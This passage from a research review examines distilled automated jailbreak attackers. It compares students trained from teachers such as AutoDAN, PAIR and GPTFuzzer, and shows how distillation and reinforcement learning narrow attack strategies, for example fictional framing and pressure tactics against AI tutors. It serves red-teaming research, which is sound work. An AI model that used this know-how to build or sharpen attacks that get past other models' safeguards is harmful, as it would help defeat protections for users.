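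Kim and Rush suggested that the method works because the student doesn't have to use parameters to model the full range of possible translations. That is reasonable when users need one good translation, but an attacker trained in the same way would learn one attack per goal and lose any strategy that never appeared in the teachers' most probable text. Some selection rules come close to this by keeping only the top-ranked attack for each goal.

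Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, paired each English sentence with its German, French and Spanish translations so that the alternatives were easy to see. The input did not indicate which language to use. An ordinary model, which writes one word at a time, nearly always kept to one language within a sentence. A model that writes all the words at once often mixed languages, because it chose each word independently of the others.

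Attackers based on ordinary language models write one token at a time, so they are unlikely to blend strategies to such an extreme. Another result applies to them more directly. When Zhou and colleagues trained the all-at-once model on the ordinary model's translations of the training sentences, each translation it produced was now usually in a single language, but more often in Spanish or French than in German.

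German, French and Spanish each made up exactly a third of the translations in the original data, but German was harder to predict. On a measure of how uncertain the translation of each word is, German scored 3.12, French 2.89 and Spanish 2.81. Zhou and colleagues suggested that this explains the student's preference. If the same applies to attackers, a student could lose a fairly common strategy because it is hard to write, while keeping a rare one that follows a simple pattern.

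The translations were also less varied than the original data. Their uncertainty score was 2.64, compared with 3.67 for all three languages together and 3.30 when the language of each sentence was chosen at random. The lower score could reflect a loss of languages, a loss of different wordings within each language, or both.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of drawing translations from the teacher, using only English to German. Plain sampling gave varied data, with an uncertainty score of 3.62, and the all-at-once student trained on it reached a BLEU of 6.6. Sampling from the ten most likely words at each step lowered the uncertainty score to 2.41 and raised BLEU to 14.6. With beam search, the uncertainty score was 1.90 and BLEU was 19.5. A developer who judged the student only by output quality would have chosen beam search, which gave the least varied data.

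This pressure to simplify depends on the student's ability. The weakest students did best with simplified data, while stronger ones benefited from more complex data that was closer to the human translations. A modern language model is far more capable than the all-at-once translator, so its developer should have less reason to simplify the teachers' attacks.

### An archive of robot behaviours

In one robotics study, researchers counted behaviours before and after compression. Some training methods produce an archive, a grid like the one of attack styles described earlier, in which each cell stands for a way of moving, such as a gait, and holds the best controller found for it. An archive can contain thousands of controllers, so Hegde, Zentner and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Behaviorally Diverse Policies with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained one generative model to produce them all.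 They then had the model generate a controller for each cell, ran it in simulation and recorded which cell its actual behaviour fell into.

| Simulated robot | Coverage of original archive | Coverage after compression | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 96.9% | 94.6% | 98% |
| Walker2D | 85.7% | 83.7% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 90.8% | 84.4% | 93% |
| Ant | 71.0% | 52.7% | 74% |

The model kept nearly all the behaviours of two robots but lost about a quarter for Ant, which has four legs and so needed twice as many measurements to describe its movement. The losses were mainly among poorly performing controllers, except for Halfcheetah, where the match was almost exact. In the training run that Hegde and colleagues illustrate, the model first learned behaviours near the centre of the grid, which often performed well, and reached the edges later. For Humanoid, the smallest of three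 models kept 77% of the archive's QD-score (the sum of performance over all filled cells), and the largest kept 94%.

The experiment shows that average performance can improve even when variety is completely lost. In one variant, a very strong constraint on the model's internal representation made it produce controllers close to the average of the archive. These controllers performed better on average than the originals but no longer followed the requested behaviours. Similarly, an attacker's success rate could rise while its strategies disappeared.

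The coverage figures are less informative about rare strategies. Each filled cell held exactly one controller, so no behaviour was rare in the training data. Hegde and colleagues also requested each behaviour explicitly, which tests whether the model can produce it, not how often it would do so unprompted. The nearest equivalent for an attacker is a student that accepts a strategy label, much as Liang and colleagues' student accepts a label for the attack's format. A developer could then test a strategy with a 2% share as often as one with a 90% share.

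The more recent *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) also keeps an explicit list of behaviours. It stores each one as a short code, which a single fixed controller turns into movement. This saves space without leaving it to chance whether a behaviour appears, but the list can contain only behaviours the controller can produce.

### Language models with several specialist teachers

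Developers who distil several specialists into one general-purpose language model usually route each prompt to a single teacher, so the teachers don't compete the way pooled attackers do. *Motif 3* (2026) describes this routing for seven specialists and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) for twelve, in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety.

The usual concern is that the student will lose a skill, and benchmark scores can detect that loss. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, each of five specialists led in its own domain and trailed the others elsewhere, so a weak score in one domain would indicate which teacher's skill was missing. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter student beat the best teacher on five of nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. Such scores count correct answers, so they could stay the same even if a teacher could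 solve a problem in three ways and the student kept only one.

*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also measures how much the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens overlap, and uses this to choose teachers and starting points and to monitor training. High overlap suggests that the student can learn from the teacher, but the measure misses unlikely openings, as does a loss limited to the top tokens.

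When specialists are merged, one teacher can still dominate the student's training, and this might also happen with attackers. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a student distilled from several specialists did no better than one distilled from the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Feedback from the instruction-following teacher varied several times as much as feedback from the mathematics teacher, so it dominated the updates. Rescaling the feedback helped, mainly by reducing the instruction-following teacher's influence. Attack teachers might likewise have unequal influence even if each supplies the same number of attacks, for example if one writes much longer or less predictable prompts.

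### When researchers measured variety

A few 2026 experiments measured more than average scores, mostly with one teacher at a time. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) compared pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. On competition mathematics, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's pass@1, but the student's pass@16 stayed far below the teacher's. On a coding benchmark, pass@16 was 73.5% before distillation and 72.9% after. A modified method designed to restore diversity improved both measures.

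These measures correspond closely to attack success rates with one attempt per goal and with 16, so a distilled attacker might improve on the first without improving on the second. But pass@16 reflects variety only when it solves additional problems, so it would not show the loss of a strategy if another one worked on the same goals.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* measured variety at individual tokens. Entropy was at least 1.0, meaning that several continuations were plausible, for 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. The student had become more certain, but this count would not detect the loss of strategy C. A 90/8/2 choice has an entropy of only 0.38, so it falls below the 1.0 cutoff even in a perfect copy of the teacher.

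*Compatibility Matters* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee for the number of different successful outputs a student can find. It assumes the teacher gives each of M kinds of successful output a probability of at least c/M. Under further assumptions, a student that minimises reverse KL gives each kind at least c/M − e, where the error e is smaller for a more compatible teacher. For example, if c/M is 8% and e is three percentage points, the student gives each kind at least 5%. If the teacher gives one kind only 2%, c/M drops to 2% and the same error leaves no guarantee for any kind.

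The most severe narrowing occurred when a model acted as its own teacher. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) simulated a model with two equally rewarded kinds of output. The teacher was the same model shown one of its own correct outputs, which made it more likely to produce similar ones. Whichever kind the model slightly preferred at the start appeared in more of the examples and so became more common, until the other kind disappeared. Penalising departures from the original model did not prevent this at any strength tested, whereas reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty preserved both kinds. An attacker trained to imitate its own successful attacks could enter a similar loop, unlike a student of separate, fixed attackers.

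## What do the distilled attackers built so far show?

Published distilled attackers usually succeed at least as often as the attackers they learned from, and one also covers more topics. But none of the results below compares a student's strategies with those of its pooled teachers in samples of equal size, so none measures how well the student retains its teachers' strategies. The results do provide some useful indirect evidence. In one case, researchers removed half of the strategies from the training data and the success rate hardly changed.

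### Three attackers and one student

Liang and colleagues' Knowledge-Distilled Attacker is the clearest example of several attackers compressed into one. Its three teachers are AutoDAN, whose genetic search starts from a single prompt that uses hypothetical framing; PAIR, which typically produces role play; and GPTFuzzer, which starts from about 80 human-written prompts of many kinds and rewrites and recombines them.

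The teachers attacked Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now dated. Liang and colleagues set a quota of 50 successful attacks for each teacher on each target, or 600 in all. They then had GPT-4o write another 200 attacks that each blended the styles of two teachers, half combining AutoDAN with PAIR and half combining GPTFuzzer with PAIR. They trained Vicuna 13B on 80% of the 800 attacks and kept the rest for validation, with no goal appearing in both sets.

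Every training example has a format label, either the teacher's name or "mixed". The student learns to write an attack for a given goal and label, and whoever runs the test chooses the label.

Each teacher contributes the same number of attacks, so no teacher's format is rare in the training data. Rare strategies are more likely to be found within a format, most obviously among GPTFuzzer's 80 starting prompts. About 160 of its 200 attacks are used for training, an average of two per starting prompt. Even if each attack were equally likely to use any of the 80 prompts, chance would leave about 11 without a training example. The real number is probably higher, because the data contain only successful attacks and some starting prompts succeed less often.

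Liang and colleagues also removed goals that the targets consistently refused, so strategies useful mainly on the hardest goals were less likely to reach the student.

### More topics than each teacher

The table shows the topic diversity ratio (different topics per prompt). AutoDAN has no figures for the two commercial models because it can't attack them directly.

| Target | AutoDAN | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | Student |
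|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.4% | 23.0% | 36.2% | 53.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.9% | 60.7% | 44.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 57.5% | 35.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4 | – | 39.8% | 36.6% | 54.0% |

The student clearly had the highest ratio on Llama 2 and GPT-4. It also had the highest ratio on Vicuna, and PAIR was slightly ahead on GPT-3.5, but the two are too close to rank on either target because each figure has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

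This is good evidence that the student doesn't repeat a handful of stories, but little evidence about whether it keeps the teacher's strategies, because topics are not strategies, as the hospital and ship examples showed. The comparison also covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out any strategy that a teacher tried often but without success.

Liang and colleagues also compared the student with each teacher separately, which is a less obvious problem. A student can outscore every teacher and still fall far short of the teachers' combined pool. Suppose each of three teachers uses ten different topics equally often. Thirty prompts from one teacher would contain 9.6 topics on average, a topic-to-prompt ratio of 32%. Thirty prompts from the pool would contain about 19, or 64%. A student that lost 15 of the pool's 30 topics would still score 44%, well above each teacher.

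The 200 attacks from GPT-4o make the result harder to interpret. When Liang and colleagues restricted the student to one label at a time, the mixed format had the highest topic diversity, and they call that format a key factor in the student's performance. Some of that diversity may therefore have come from GPT-4o rather than from the teachers. They do not report training a second student without the GPT-4o attacks, which would have separated the two sources.

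Surprisingly, the single-label tests also showed that the student covered more topics with AutoDAN's label than AutoDAN itself did. Liang and colleagues suggest that the student picked up patterns from the other formats during training. If so, a label doesn't confine the student to one teacher's strategies, and an attack with AutoDAN's label might contain role play learned from PAIR. Counting labels would then be a poor substitute for counting strategies. Liang and colleagues give no breakdown of strategies for either the teachers or the student.

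### How well each format survived

The labels do allow a direct comparison of effectiveness. The next table shows the share of 50 goals an attacker achieved within 30 attempts. Each cell gives the teacher's figure first, then the figure for the student using that teacher's label.

| Format | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 16% / 84% | 62% / 98% | – / 98% | – / 88% |
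| PAIR | 22% / 14% | 90% / 100% | 74% / 90% | 34% / 64% |
| GPTFuzzer | 38% / 42% | 100% / 100% | 88% / 94% | 78% / 76% |

The student matched or beat the teacher in almost every case. Liang and colleagues attribute its large gain over AutoDAN mainly to training only on successful attacks. A teacher, by contrast, has to search for an attack that works.

PAIR's format on Llama 2 is the main exception. PAIR succeeded on 11 of the 50 goals and the student on 7. Both succeeded in about 1% of single attempts, so the student had about as many successes, but on fewer goals. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. The gap was much wider under a more lenient judge, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, PAIR succeeded on 96% of goals and the student on 56%.

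Liang and colleagues say the student did worst with PAIR's format against Llama 2 because PAIR seldom succeeded against that target and so supplied little training data for it. This suggests that PAIR didn't fill its quota of 50 there. We would expect the same result from filtering on success, which leaves the student with the fewest examples where its teacher succeeds least. But one combination of teacher and target is weak evidence for a general rule, and the student used PAIR's format well against the other three targets.

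### Choosing formats by past success

A student that has learned every format can still stop using some of them. For the diversity comparison, Liang and colleagues didn't choose labels evenly. If N(F) is the number of earlier successes with format F, they drew format F with probability

exp(0.1 N(F)) / Σ exp(0.1 N(F′)),

where the sum runs over all four formats. The table applies this formula to the success counts they list for each target, which appear in brackets.

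| Label | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 81.5% (74) | 34.7% (96) | 62.1% (92) | 58.9% (78) |
| PAIR | 0.06% (2) | 2.1% (68) | 0.06% (22) | 0.2% (22) |
| GPTFuzzer | 11.0% (54) | 34.7% (96) | 3.8% (64) | 1.3% (40) |
| Mixed | 7.4% (50) | 28.4% (94) | 34.1% (86) | 39.5% (74) |

On Llama 2, PAIR's label should appear about once in the 1,500 attempts of a full test. If each teacher makes up a third of the pool, PAIR's format has a retention of about 0.002. This figure somewhat overstates the loss, because the mixed format also draws on PAIR.

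The formula favors the more successful format so strongly because it uses the number of successes rather than the success rate. Suppose one format succeeds in 50% of attempts and another in 40%. After 100 attempts with each, the first has ten more successes and becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. After 1,000 attempts with each, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, even though the success rates are the same as before.

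In practice the concentration seems to have been even stronger. On Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the student had exactly the same success rates under this rule as with AutoDAN's label alone, at every reported number of attempts. So the topic diversity figures for those two targets probably come from a student that used one format almost exclusively.

The format that succeeded most often in the past isn't always the best one now. On a second set of 200 goals, with Vicuna 7B as the target, PAIR's label succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts, GPTFuzzer's in 31.2%, the mixed format in 18.2% and AutoDAN's in 12.0%. Yet the formula gives PAIR's label the smallest share of the four, 2.1%.

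Liang and colleagues also tried a version that updates the counts during the test. This version can settle on whichever label happens to succeed first, because each success makes that label more likely to be used again. On Vicuna 7B its success rate was 31.0%, almost the same as for GPTFuzzer's label alone, so it probably settled on that label and missed the better one. On Mistral 7B it scored 66.5%, compared with 66.6% for AutoDAN's label alone and 72.0% for GPTFuzzer's.

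Drawing all four labels equally often would have avoided this narrowing. Doing so lowered the share of the original 50 goals achieved within 30 attempts from 84% to 72% on Llama 2, but changed it by no more than two percentage points on the other three targets. A developer can make this change without retraining anything, because the narrowing comes from how the test chooses labels.

### Learning from one attacker's record

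A developer can also distil an attacker's training history instead of the finished attacker. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in two stages in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. Their target models were small or are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later work has built on the method.

The first stage trains the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Most reinforcement learning looks for the outputs with the highest reward. A GFlowNet instead aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so that good but not outstanding outputs keep a share. Lee and colleagues' reward for a prompt x has two parts:

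log R(x) = (1/β) × (average log-probability that the response is toxic) + (1/γ) × (log-probability of x under the original model).

The first part rewards prompts that work and the second rewards natural language. The constants β and γ control how much more often the attacker writes the best prompts. Suppose two equally natural prompts have average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.3 for a toxic response. The attacker should write the better one 1.2 times as often with β = 1, 7.4 times as often with β = 0.1, and almost 500 million times as often with β = 0.01. Proportional sampling therefore keeps the weaker prompt in the attacker's output only if β is large enough, but a large β also makes the attacker write more prompts that don't work.

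In the second stage, Lee and colleagues took the prompts that the attacker had written during training and kept those that scored above a threshold on each part of the reward. They then fine-tuned the original model on these prompts by maximum likelihood, the same loss that a student trained on teacher text would use. All the kept prompts count equally, regardless of their exact rewards.

The record can also contain strategies that the finished attacker has abandoned. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 prompts to the record in each of ten periods. It uses strategy C in 10% of the prompts in the first period and never again. C then makes up 1% of the record, so a student trained on the record would get 100 examples of a strategy that the finished attacker doesn't use.

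Retraining greatly improved the attacker. Against a small Gemma model, the first-stage attacker drew a toxic response with 11.6% of its prompts, and the retrained one with 85.2%. For Llama 2 7B, the record held 9,021 prompts. The retrained attacker succeeded against Llama 2 7B with 62.7% of its prompts, and the mean cosine distance between its prompts was 0.68. When Lee and colleagues varied β, the first-stage attacker lost much of either its diversity or its success, while the retrained attacker kept both at most settings. The first stage took nearly 42 hours, and the second took two.

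Lee and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from each attacker. But they compared the student with the attacker from the end of the first stage, although the student was trained on the record, where every prompt had passed a toxicity threshold. Compared with the record, the student's success rate of 62.7% looks more like a loss than a gain. They give no diversity figure for the record, so the student's 0.68 could be higher or lower than that of its training data.

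The method also depends on the first stage finding prompts that pass the thresholds. When Lee and colleagues replaced the GFlowNet with another form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for novelty, the attacker found no such prompts against Llama 2, so the second stage had no training data.

### Pooling successive attackers

One attacker's record contains only the prompts that attacker found, so Yun and colleagues widened it by changing the target during training. After every 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step run, they fine-tuned the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restarted the attacker from its original weights. Prompts that had worked before no longer earned a reward, so each new attacker had to find different ones. They then pooled the prompts from all five attackers and trained a final attacker on them by maximum likelihood, which is close to distilling five teachers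 into one student.

The baseline was the two-stage method of Lee and colleagues, with a fixed target. Its printed examples were all attempts to find out where somebody lives or is. Both final attackers went through the same retraining step, so the baseline's attacker was narrower because the record it was retrained on was narrower.

Yun and colleagues report attacks in 6 of 11 hazard categories with the changing target, and print one example from each in their appendix. Examples from runs with other targets, another attacker and another classifier add three more categories. These examples show that attacks in the categories occur but not how often, and the appendices contain no category counts for each round or for the final attacker. A curve of diversity by round rises and then levels off after five rounds, which suggests that later attackers added something new to the record.

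Counts by round would help because the later attackers' discoveries may be rare in the pool. Those attackers faced targets that had learned to refuse the easier prompts, so they may have collected fewer successes. If the last attacker supplied only 450 of 10,000 stored prompts, a perfect student would write that attacker's kind of prompt 4.5% of the time, or about 46 times in a sample of 1,024. A student with a retention of 0.1 would write it about five times. A developer would least want to lose the last attacker's prompts, because they still worked after four rounds of safety training.

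This result concerns goals more than strategies. The attackers in this experiment choose their own goals, and their prompts are at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for role play or an elaborate hypothetical. A student that kept all nine categories might still use only one attack strategy.

Yun and colleagues also tested a larger attacker. It raised the share of toxic responses from 87% to 97%, while the mean cosine distance fell from 0.78 to 0.65. The fall suggests that the larger attacker's attacks were less diverse, but results differed enough between runs that it could be noise, and Yun and colleagues consider diversity to be preserved.

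### Six techniques in equal shares

The experiment with the most exactly known training mix comes from education. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) studies AI tutors instructed to guide pupils without revealing the answer. The attacker targets the tutor by playing a pupil who wants the answer without doing the work.

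Zhao and colleagues sorted the attacks into six techniques. Three are blunt: demanding the answer, applying emotional pressure, and deliberately giving a wrong answer to provoke a correction. The other three are persuasive: inventing a context in which revealing the answer makes sense, appealing to rapport, and reframing the request. To create training data, they ran conversations of up to ten turns on 1,000 maths problems. At each turn, a program chose one of the six at random and sent a prepared message. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on these conversations.

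The messages here are drawn at random from a list, without a teacher model, so each technique's share is fixed at one sixth. To calculate retention, someone would only need to label a sample of the fine-tuned attacker's messages.

Zhao and colleagues labelled the messages of the same model without fine-tuning, when its instructions included three examples of each technique. It relied overwhelmingly on two of the six techniques, invented context and reframing, and often slipped into cooperating with the tutor. The base model therefore strongly favours some techniques, and a student model might drift back towards them after training. Their tests of the fine-tuned attacker report whether the tutor gave the answer away, not the mix of techniques.

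In one useful test, some techniques were left out of the training data. The figures are the share of conversations in which the tutor revealed the answer.

| Techniques in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 34% | 70% | 82% |
| Five, without deliberate wrong answers | 29% | 69% | 81% |
| The three persuasive ones | 32% | 74% | 83% |
| The three blunt ones | 21% | 24% | 73% |

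An attacker trained without the three blunt techniques succeeded about as often as one trained on all six, and slightly more often against two of the tutors. A developer who saw only the success rates would have no reason to suspect that half of the techniques were missing. Zhao and colleagues still chose the version trained on all six, for variety.

Removing the persuasive techniques had a large effect on the success rate, at least against the 32-billion-parameter tutor. Losing a strategy lowers the success rate when the remaining strategies can't replace it, which depends on the target. In a separate test with prepared messages, demanding the answer worked in 77% of conversations with the smallest tutor and 6% of those with the largest. An attacker without this technique would miss a serious weakness in the smallest tutor, but its overall success rate might not fall, because other techniques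 also work on that tutor.

The fine-tuned attacker also did better than the prepared messages against two of the three tutors (70% to 46% and 82% to 75%) and worse against Llama (34% to 40%). Unlike a prepared message, the attacker can respond to what the tutor has just written, so the gains don't imply a better mix of techniques. The experiment also doesn't test rare strategies, since every technique had the same share.

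### Students that outperform their teachers

Other work on distilled attackers reports success rates but does not compare strategies. In *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distilled one teacher into a much smaller student. The student was more successful than the teacher on all four targets, which were again older models.

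| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 54.5% | 54.4% | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Student | 63.0% | 56.2% | 50.0% | 86.2% |

A student can make such gains while losing strategies. Suppose 13.5% of the teacher's attacks used strategies that never worked on GPT-4, and the rest succeeded 63% of the time. A student that only dropped the failing strategies would rise from 54.5% to 63% without improving a single attack. The student may instead have learned to write better attacks with the same strategies. We can't tell from the success rates which happened.

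A more recent attacker, built to test AI agents, also has only one teacher. *SIRAJ* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on structured versions of the teacher's reasoning doubled its success rate, and that it then outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The paper also reports that coverage of risky outcomes and tool-use sequences rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5. That gain comes from a separate step that generates the initial test cases, so it isn't evidence that the distilled model kept its teacher's variety.

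### What each comparison can show

The table sets out what each student learned from and what its developers compared it with.

| | Source of training data | Main comparison | Evidence on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Three attackers, plus synthetic mixtures | Each teacher separately | Topics in successful attacks |
| Lee and colleagues | One attacker's filtered record | The same attacker before retraining | Embedding distance |
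| Yun and colleagues | Successive attackers' pooled records | Attackers trained by other methods | Embedding and category distance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Prepared messages in equal shares | Prepared messages and prompted attackers | Success after leaving techniques out |
| Li and colleagues | One teacher | That teacher | None between teacher and student |

Only two teams pooled several attackers (Liang and colleagues, and Yun and colleagues), and neither drew equal-sized samples from the pool and the student. Lee and colleagues used equal-sized samples but compared against the wrong teacher for this purpose. Tava also used equal-sized samples, but the baseline was the untrained attacker.

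The missing comparison wouldn't require a new attacker. Liang and colleagues said they would release their student and its training set. With both, someone could classify the strategies in the 600 teacher attacks, have the student write attacks on the same goals using the three teachers' labels in equal proportion, and classify the strategies in those attacks the same way. Leaving out the mixed label would remove the most direct influence of the synthetic attacks, but not what the student had learned from them.

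The 600 attacks are all successes, so this test would measure only what training lost and miss what filtering had already removed. To measure both, the developer would have to run the teachers again and keep the failed attacks too.

The size of the training set also limits how well the test could track rare strategies. With 600 attacks from the teachers, even an unlimited number from the student would give only about an 80% chance of detecting that a strategy's share had fallen from 5% to 2.5%. For a strategy with a 2% share, like C in the running example, the chance of detecting a fall by half is closer to 40%.

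## How much does reinforcement learning narrow an attacker?

Many attackers that could serve as teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacker when its prompts work and makes it more likely to write similar ones. If this training has already removed a strategy from every teacher, a student can't learn it from them. Measuring retention would not reveal the loss, because retention compares the student only with the teachers as they are now. A developer may also use reinforcement learning after distillation to make the student more successful, which could remove strategies that the student had copied correctly.

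### Why a reward for success favours common strategies

Several recent attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on one goal, say 16, and each earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attack according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and that of each failure is −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

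Strategy C from the running example has a 2% share, so it is absent from 72% of groups of 16. If A succeeds in such a group, training makes A more likely, which leaves less probability for C even though the attacker never tried C in that group.

C can also lose ground on average, not just by bad luck. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that chooses directly among a few outcomes. If strategy s has share pₛ, and aₛ is its success rate minus the learner's average success rate, then ln(p_A / p_C) changes at the rate

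p_A a_A − p_C a_C.

Suppose A and C succeed equally often and B succeeds less often. A and C are then equally far above the average success rate, but A's update is 45 times as large as C's because A's share is 45 times as large. By the time training has cut B's share from 8% to 0.8%, C's share has fallen by about two thirds, from 2% to 0.7%, even though C works as well as A.

The formula supports a weaker claim than Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable. If all three strategies succeeded equally often, every a would be zero and their shares would stop drifting on average, leaving only changes due to chance. A rare strategy that works better than the others gains share, though slowly at first, because its update is multiplied by its small share.

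### What a penalty for leaving the base model preserves

Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, on the KL divergence between the attacker and the model it started from. For a reward r, the best possible attacker then gives each text y a probability proportional to

(base probability of y) × exp(r(y) / β),

a standard result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives. When the reward is 1 or 0, every successful text gains the same factor, so successful texts keep their original proportions. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model with its failures filtered out, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows. In theory, then, reinforcement learning should cost C no more than filtering the training data would. If C succeeds as often as the other strategies, it should keep its 2%.

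Real attackers can fall well short of this, partly because they can't tell in advance exactly which wordings will work. If an attacker can learn only that A succeeds 50% of the time and C 45%, those rates replace r in the formula. With β = 0.1, C's probability relative to A's falls to 61% of its original value. With β = 0.005, it falls to 1/22,000 of that value. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the penalty as a guarantee against mode collapse because the optimum gives every option some probability, but C still has some probability after a 22,000-fold reduction.

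Limited capacity can also narrow an attacker. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which succeed. One imperfect model stays close to the right proportions among the three but fails 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and fails 2% of the time. The second model scores higher when the penalty weight β is below about 0.06, so a developer who lowers the penalty to raise the success rate also favors a narrower model.

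A stronger penalty also has a drawback. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it but lowered accuracy in training. The penalty also can't add variety that the base model lacks. If the base model uses A 45 times as often as C and both always work, the optimal policy keeps that ratio.

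### Early attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the first well-known example, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a 280-billion-parameter model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on the same model. Without further training, 3.7% of half a million questions succeeded. They fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions and then applied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, trying three weights for the penalty.

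With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the word "invisible". If almost none of the original questions contained that word, questions without it fell from nearly all of the total to 22%. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset. The weakest and strongest weights were 0.3 and 0.4, so a fairly small change in one setting had a large effect.

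*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) tested an attacker without the diversity term normally included in its reward. The attacker converged on a very narrow set of prompts, both when trained to elicit toxic replies and when trained to elicit false ones.

### More varied words, the same framing

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that narrowing persists in much stronger attackers. Their method, AdvGRPO, rewards the attacker for how fully the target complies and for the quality of the prompt. Against GPT-4.1, a 14-billion-parameter attacker limited to one message succeeded on 23% of a standard set of goals before training and 79% after. For a version that could continue the conversation, the success rate rose from 59% to 90%. During training, the attackers came to use a narrow set of framings, mostly presenting the request as material for a thriller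 or crime novel.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token entropy, the attacker's uncertainty about each next token. One adds a reward for entropy in the first five tokens, where the attack's strategy usually becomes clear. The other, called on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, rebalances the updates so they don't lower entropy overall. They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per goal.

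| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means less repetition) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Entropy-flow optimisation kept entropy stable, but the fictional framing remained dominant. The bonus increased variety somewhat but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points, and a bonus 1.5 times as large made the attacks incoherent.

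Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are because the choice of strategy contributes so little to it. The entropy of the 90/8/2 choice is only 0.002 per token when spread over a 200-token attack, so an attacker could stop using B and C completely with almost no change in its average entropy. Averaging over only the first five tokens raises the figure to 0.08, but an attacker can still earn the entropy bonus by varying how it introduces the same novel.

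Whether the bonus added any strategies depends on how one counts them. With the bonus, the attacks included documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultants' briefings, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider superficial variations on one approach. A list that separates fiction from invented professional contexts would count at least two strategies. The paper also gives no diversity scores for the attacker before training, so the table compares remedies but doesn't show how much variety reinforcement learning had removed.

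Some of the narrowing may come from the attacker's instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded prompts for following a strategy described in those instructions, and they suggest that training with several descriptions might help. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions, using 36,220 training inputs that combined goals with specific examples and suggested ways of disguising the request. GRPO raised average success on the training goals from 34% to 85%, yet the successful attacks were only slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model. The trained attacker tended to use the disguises it was given, so much of the variety came from its inputs. The varied instructions could plausibly explain why this attacker lost less diversity, but the two experiments also used different models, rewards and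 measures, so they don't demonstrate it.

### Three runs measured from start to finish

The most detailed measurements come from Tava, who trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker in three GRPO runs. The attacker's instructions named no strategies, and its only reward was success. After every second attacker update, Tava also trained the target, the small model Phi-4-mini, to refuse attacks that had worked. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

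Tava measured attack diversity on 26 goals kept out of training. The metric, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), is the spread of the attacks' embeddings relative to the spread for the untrained attacker. The table shows the scheduled checks. First-attempt success is the share of the 26 goals on which the first attack worked against the original, untrained target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
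| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Same, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

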